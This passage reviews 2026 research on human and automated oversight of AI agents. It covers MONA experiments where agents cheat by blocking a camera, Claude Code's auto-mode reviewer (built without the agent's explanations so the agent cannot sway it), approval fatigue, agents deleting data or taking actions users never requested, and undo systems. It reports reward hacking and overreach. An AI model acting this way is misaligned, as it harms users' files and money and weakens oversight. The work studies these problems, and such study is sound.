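The MONA experiments sometimes used better approval than any real overseer would give. In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated it from the behaviour of an agent that already did the right thing. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal approval with approval from a program that learned from examples.

Heath first checked the original result using data that MONA's authors had released, without repeating the full training.

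| | Blocked the camera to cheat | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0% | 11.9% |

For the learned version, Heath trained one simple model to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and another to predict whether it would cheat. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated but rarely completed the task.

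Heath points out that the absence of cheating may not mean much, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent honest agent or brought the cheating back.

The learned approval also relied on examples of cheating that someone had already identified. MONA is supposed to help when the overseer can't recognise a hack, so a harder test would leave those examples out. The overseer would have to judge moves by whether they seemed useful, as a person would.

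*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes a further weakness of hindsight feedback for agents whose results a program can check. Training only on the result rewards a lucky success as much as one the agent had good reason to expect, and penalizes a failure the agent foresaw as much as one that surprised it. This resembles outcome bias, except that here the bias is part of the training. The paper considers the surprising failure more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes in an action is likely to repeat it. It proposes comparing the agent's prediction with what happened and using the gap as part of the training signal.

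Developers could similarly ask human raters for one rating before showing them the consequences and another afterwards. Liang and colleagues did this in their shopping study, though only to compare the finished chatbots. Average satisfaction fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback and rose by 0.02 for the other. A large fall suggests that a chatbot oversells. A large rise would be harder to interpret, because both the rigged and the brilliant plan in the example of the four business plans look much better after the result than before. But the overseer could use it to choose which plans to investigate before rewarding them.

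## Approving plans and actions in deployed AI agents

People who use AI agents approve plans and actions while doing their own work, often with their own files, accounts and money at stake. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to let users recover deleted bookmarks. In plan mode, as Felder, Cena and Chen explain in *Waypoint* (2026), the agent traces how the relevant parts of the code depend on each other and proposes which files to change and how. The programmer can accept this plan or send it back with comments.

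A permission request covers a single action, such as running a command or deleting a file. The agent pauses until the user allows or refuses the action, and a busy user may answer hundreds of requests a day. Personal agents, which handle email, travel and shopping, can also request permission before they buy a ticket or read a bank statement.

Accepting a plan doesn't settle every action within it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user who accepts a plan in Claude Code also chooses whether to keep approving each edit or leave the reviewing to an automated check called auto mode.

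Even a single action can be hard to judge from its description. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

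### What Claude Code's users approve

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

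A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if the other 3% were harmful. To measure attention, researchers need to know how often people approve dangerous requests, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no damage.

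The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to review the agent's proposed actions. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When they included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. An overseer reading a plan usually has to rely on the kind of explanation that the designers removed.

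Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

### How far the figures can be trusted

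Anthropic had an interest in a good result because it was testing its own product, which it then made the default for most paying individuals and teams. In October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. However, Anthropic also published less flattering figures. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

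The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so people protecting their own files might catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. In the earlier evaluation, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its high score on the planted commands probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

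The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Each session contained only one planted command, so the comparison is between different testers. Those who got through 50 requests before the planted command appeared may have clicked faster from the start.

The comparison of real sessions has a different weakness, because it measures serious harm as a share of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manually approved sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

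Users often reject a plan to ask for changes, which is a simple explanation for the gap between 39% and 3% that has little to do with vigilance. If users sent plans back until they accepted one for every task, an average of 1.64 plans per task would produce a 39% rejection rate. Plans also contain more to disagree with than a single command does. Felder and colleagues note that engineers approved 82% of plans in a deployment of another coding tool, HULA. The rejection rate may therefore depend heavily on the tool and on what counts as a rejection.

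People may reject more plans without reading them closely. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or letting plans through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Another barely looked at the code because they had already read the plan, although an agent may not follow an accepted plan. A third had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out.

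Anthropic's figures also cover only approval, because nobody asked users later whether they endorsed the results. The harm grades for real sessions come closest to measuring endorsement, but a model assigned them, and a user might have disagreed with its assessment or never noticed the damage.

### Approval fatigue in other studies

Independent studies also find that many people pay little attention to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group of 16 agent users, of whom only three read requests carefully and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

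A refusal can also fail to achieve what the user wanted. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and switched to another method, and it was unclear whether that method respected the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

People outside the software industry approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond what those tasks required, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

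The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed, on average, 40% of the seven extra actions. Much of this came from a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed and many would probably welcome. Without the call, they allowed 32% of the rest. One in five let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling.

Another 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could answer "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about the extra actions, they approved 67% of them. In 56 cases, a person in this group had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take the action, but they approved it in 24 of those cases. People can therefore contradict themselves before they see any result, depending on whether they are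 considering an example in advance or answering a request during a task.

Participants in every group felt in control, including those who had set rules and blocked the fewest extra actions. But the actions were imaginary, and the questionnaire afterwards had no question about regret.

### Regret and undone work

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) came closer to measuring later regret. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, for five everyday tasks with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated, out of 5, the result and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

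| Task | Success | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to anyone first, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to wait for a review. Submitting the wrong assignment would have been worse than sending a clumsy email, but the students could check the file before submitting it.

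Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. It differs from later regret as defined here, because the students mostly accepted the result and objected to losing the final decision. The wording of the question may also have produced some of the unanimity. Students had to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, so they could cite the missing preview without wishing the email had not been sent.

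The amount of work people undo is a measure of their later judgment that doesn't depend on what they say. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the versions users saved to their projects. Users deleted about 30% before saving, and the agent itself replaced most of the remaining unsaved code. Users also interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their turns.

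Whether users keep an agent's code doesn't always show whether they endorse it. They may delete code that was only temporary or experimental, and they may keep code without knowing its flaws. Users kept 65% of the agents' code when agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote it together. Yet an automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in project updates written almost entirely by agents. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that users may have kept more of this code because they checked it less.

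Project maintainers make a more formal judgment when they decide whether to accept an agent's finished code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 such contributions. Maintainers accepted 71.5% and closed 21.6% without accepting them. They could read the code instead of a plan, but they had to decide before most of its consequences occurred.

One could also track how long accepted code lasts before somebody changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code because earlier studies had disagreed about whether people change agents' code sooner than human code. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed its code sooner. But these analyses treated every line as independent, although one edit often changes many lines in the same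 project. After Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. An earlier study that Rahman and colleagues describe found that people most often modified AI-created files to add features, which does not suggest that they regretted accepting the files. Bad code can also remain unchanged because nobody looks at it. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would record what users think of a plan before the agent starts and ask the same users about the result weeks later.

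### Letting the agent act first

Some approvals may be unnecessary if the user can reverse what the agent does. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, propose letting an agent act first and having the user check the result, which they argue is often easier than checking code beforehand. Their software relies on a way to undo actions and on limits to the damage from actions that can't be undone.

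Suppose an agent rewrites a draft report. GoEx restricts the agent to one folder and uses Git, which records earlier versions of files. The user reads the new draft and either keeps it or restores the old one. They learn much more from the draft than they would have from a description such as "tighten the argument and shorten section two".

Users need less confidence before approving a plan if they can undo a bad result. Suppose a good rewrite of a draft gains the user 1 point, and a bad one that reaches a client loses 9. Without a later check, approval is worthwhile only if the chance of a good rewrite is above 90%. If the user always notices a bad rewrite before it reaches the client, and restoring the old draft means a loss of only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9%.

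But if the user misses one bad rewrite in ten, the expected cost of a bad rewrite is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.99

and the threshold rises to about 50%. Undo therefore helps much less when people overlook mistakes, as many participants in the plan-then-execute study did even after seeing the result. Users also need to know that something changed. In the schedule task, OpenClaw saved a file that eight of the 20 students were surprised to find.

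A sent email is different because its effects are outside the user's control. Suppose an agent sends a salary list to the wrong colleague. Even if the user spots the mistake at once, the colleague may already have read the list, and restoring the user's mailbox won't change that. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same distinction between restoring a file and undoing a disclosure.

For such cases, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting the damage, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. GoEx also gives the agent access only to services the user's request mentions, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't expose the user's bank account. This wouldn't have protected the salary list, since the user did ask for an email. It would have helped more to let the agent write the email freely but have the user approve the exact text and recipient before it went out.

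Payments can sometimes be reversed, but a buyer can't count on a shop to give a refund. *NaSh* (2025), a design for controlling a computer in ordinary language, notes that a service might allow cancellation only for a limited time, or cancel an order without returning the money. It proposes that each service state these conditions whenever an agent uses it. If an agent booked a hotel with free cancellation for 48 hours and a flight with free cancellation for 24, the user would know to check the whole trip within a day.

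Patil and colleagues recommend checking afterwards in some cases but not all. They say that tasting a cake tells one more than reading the recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check how the auditor worked. People liked photographic prints less when they could exchange them than when they had to keep them, and they may react the same way to an agent's work if they can undo it. Patil and colleagues present a design and don't test whether users are better at judging results than descriptions.

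### Undo systems since GoEx

Developers have since built more elaborate ways to reverse an agent's work. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, for each step of a plan and runs these actions in reverse order if the plan fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the computer and the agent's working memory to an earlier point, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can learn from it.

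An agent returned to an earlier point after paying a bill may pay it again, and the bank may treat the second request as new because the agent worded it slightly differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore stresses keeping a record of every action that has affected the outside world. One system it covers, Planarian, stores compensating actions for changes on other computers, which helps only if such actions exist and work.

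*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's changes. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects on the outside world, such as payments.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review because users can inspect and reverse those edits later with version control. It reviews most other actions before they run. This saves attention for actions that are harder to reverse, but a user who never looks at the edits doesn't benefit from being able to reverse them.

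Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. Neither study tested whether these changes would lead people to approve fewer actions they later regret.
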